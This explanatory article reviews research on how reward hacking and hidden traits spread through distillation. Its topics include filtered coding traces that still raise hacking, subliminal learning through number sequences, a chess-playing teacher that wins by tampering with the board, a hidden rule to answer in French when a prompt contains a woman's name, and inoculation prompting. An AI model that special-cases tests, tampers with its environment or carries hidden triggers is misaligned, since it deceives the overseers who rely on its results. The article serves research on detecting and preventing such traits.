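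Anthropic has also changed how often models reward hack by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents, to study whether models act on things they have only read about in training. Most of the change came in the first 59 million tokens, which is far more text than 146 traces.

### Objections to the experiment

The most obvious objection is that the judge may have missed some hacks in the training set, and at first it had. Azarbal and colleagues read many of the traces themselves, especially those with words such as "incorrect" or "test", and removed two or three special-cased programs that the judge had accepted.

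That is between 1% and 2% of the set, which might be enough to matter. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying reward hacking, reports that distillation on about 15,600 samples strongly affected how much models hacked in later reinforcement learning, although only 1.2% of the samples contained hacks. That is still nearly 190 samples, and the effect appeared after further training.

The researchers first saw the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, which is the better answer to the objection. The model reasoned about a problem and then chose between two programs, one of which was special-cased. Its choice showed whether it had hacked, so no judge was needed.

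A selection effect is another possible explanation. If the filter removed the problems that are easiest to hack, the remaining traces might discuss hacking mainly where the model had no good way to do it. Sampling ten solutions per problem makes this less likely, because even a problem the model hacks 90% of the time has a 65% chance of yielding at least one honest solution. Selection could still have an effect, since the honest solutions to such a problem may discuss the tests unusually often.

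Readers also rightly criticised the comparison between honest traces with the prompt deleted and hacks with the prompt kept. A model trained on hacks together with an instruction to hack may mostly learn to follow instructions, so that run is a weak baseline. The fairer comparison deletes the prompt in both cases, and there training on hacks increased reward hacking more than training on honest solutions did. Filtering out the hacks therefore reduced the increase but did not prevent it.

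The largest gap is that nobody trained a model on the honest programs alone, without the reasoning. If hacking no longer rose, the reasoning would be the likely cause, but if it still rose, something in the code itself would have to be responsible. The researchers agreed that this test would be valuable. They also predicted, but did not show, that halving the number of traces that mention tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models.

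The experiment is also small, with 146 traces and one kind of coding task, and its system prompt openly encouraged hacking. Azarbal and colleagues say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. Their result is best read as showing that perfect labels on final answers don't guarantee good behaviour, even on new problems of the same kind.

### Subliminal learning

The gap between 40% and 70% in those predictions reflects a second possible cause. GPT-4o-mini was trained on its own traces, and a model can pick up a trait from another copy of itself through text that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in July 2025 and named it subliminal learning.

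In the standard experiment, a system prompt tells the teacher, for example, that it loves owls, and the teacher then continues sequences of random numbers. The researchers remove outputs that contain anything but numbers and separators. They fine-tune a student on the rest without the system prompt, then ask for its favourite animal. The student names owls more often than it did before fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or chains of thought.

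The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred wolves. The share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. But when they tested the student without the default system prompt used in training, the share was only 12.9%.

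In Blank and colleagues' explanation, a system prompt about loving cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same weights can best predict those numbers by learning a similar shift, and so it also learns the love of cats. The same direction has a different meaning in a different model. OLMo, an open model, became worse at predicting Qwen's numbers when they applied the corresponding shift to it.

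Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. Later work suggests that a shared base isn't strictly necessary but makes a great difference. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models on number sequences and counted the students that were more likely to name the target animal than any control student was. The first three rows compare versions of one model, Pythia.

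| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

This dependence helps separate the two explanations for the hacking result. Training on GPT-4o-mini's traces led to more hacking than standard training in every model tested. Subliminal learning alone should have had little effect on the other models, so the visible content of the reasoning probably matters. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, as expected if subliminal learning added to it. However, all of these models come from OpenAI and some may be closely related, so a student model from another company would be a cleaner test.

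### Hacking learned from numbers

A preference for owls is harmless, and its transfer may not tell us much about worse traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that an experiment with a teacher that prefers owls can't show whether the student acquires the preference or only a tendency to mention owls.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a tendency to hack passes from teacher to student. Their teacher was Qwen3.6-27B, with its activations shifted so that it cheated at chess. It played a chess engine in an environment where it could win only by tampering with the game, for instance by overwriting the position of the pieces, and it won 90.6% of its games. The teacher then wrote 100,000 number sequences, and the researchers used them to train three students with the same base model.

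The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Students trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher, or from teachers with random shifts, hacked in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers does not by itself make a model cheat. The estimates are rough because each student played 64 games, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

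A developer who distils ordinary text should not apply that figure directly, because these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the tokens it wrote. In another of the team's experiments, the trait was a hidden rule to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on probabilities needed 90,000 number sequences to partly learn the rule. A student trained on the written tokens needed millions, and at its best followed the rule 17% of the time.

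Ordinary SFT was enough to transfer a simpler skill. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated questions. After training on those answers, a student with the same base model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. A student based on NVIDIA's Nemotron scored 9.5%, about the same as before, although it could learn the task when trained on it directly.

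It is less clear how much of this applies to a typical distillation run. Nief's team found that the effect disappears when all of the student's weights are trained, instead of only the small set of added weights that a method called LoRA trains. Tang and colleagues did find the effect with all weights trained, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. The developers most at risk are probably those who use one version of a model to write training data for another version, as many self-training pipelines do.

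Choosing a teacher from a different model family greatly reduces the subliminal risk, but it doesn't prevent reasoning that openly discusses getting around tests. Filtering the reasoning could catch such discussion, but it would miss a subliminal signal in a list of numbers. More generally, Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

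### Keeping the instruction in the training prompt

Re-contextualization, like training on answer-conditioned traces, hides from the student the part of the prompt that the teacher was responding to. Inoculation prompting does the opposite. When the data has an unwanted trait, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the trait during training, so that the student associates the trait with the instruction. *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) describes a small test with training responses that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the student became almost as playful as it did under neutral prompts, but hardly any briefer.

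This suggests that if the teacher wrote its traces under a system prompt that encourages something the student shouldn't do, the developer should either keep that prompt in the training examples or generate new traces without it. Generating new traces is safer, because keeping the prompt, known as inoculation, hides the trait more than it removes it.

The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), describes models trained on insecure code, which can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Models trained with prompts that described them as malicious and evil behaved normally under default prompts. But a system prompt saying they were evil easily brought the malicious behavior back, and the prompt "You write secure code." also did so to some degree.
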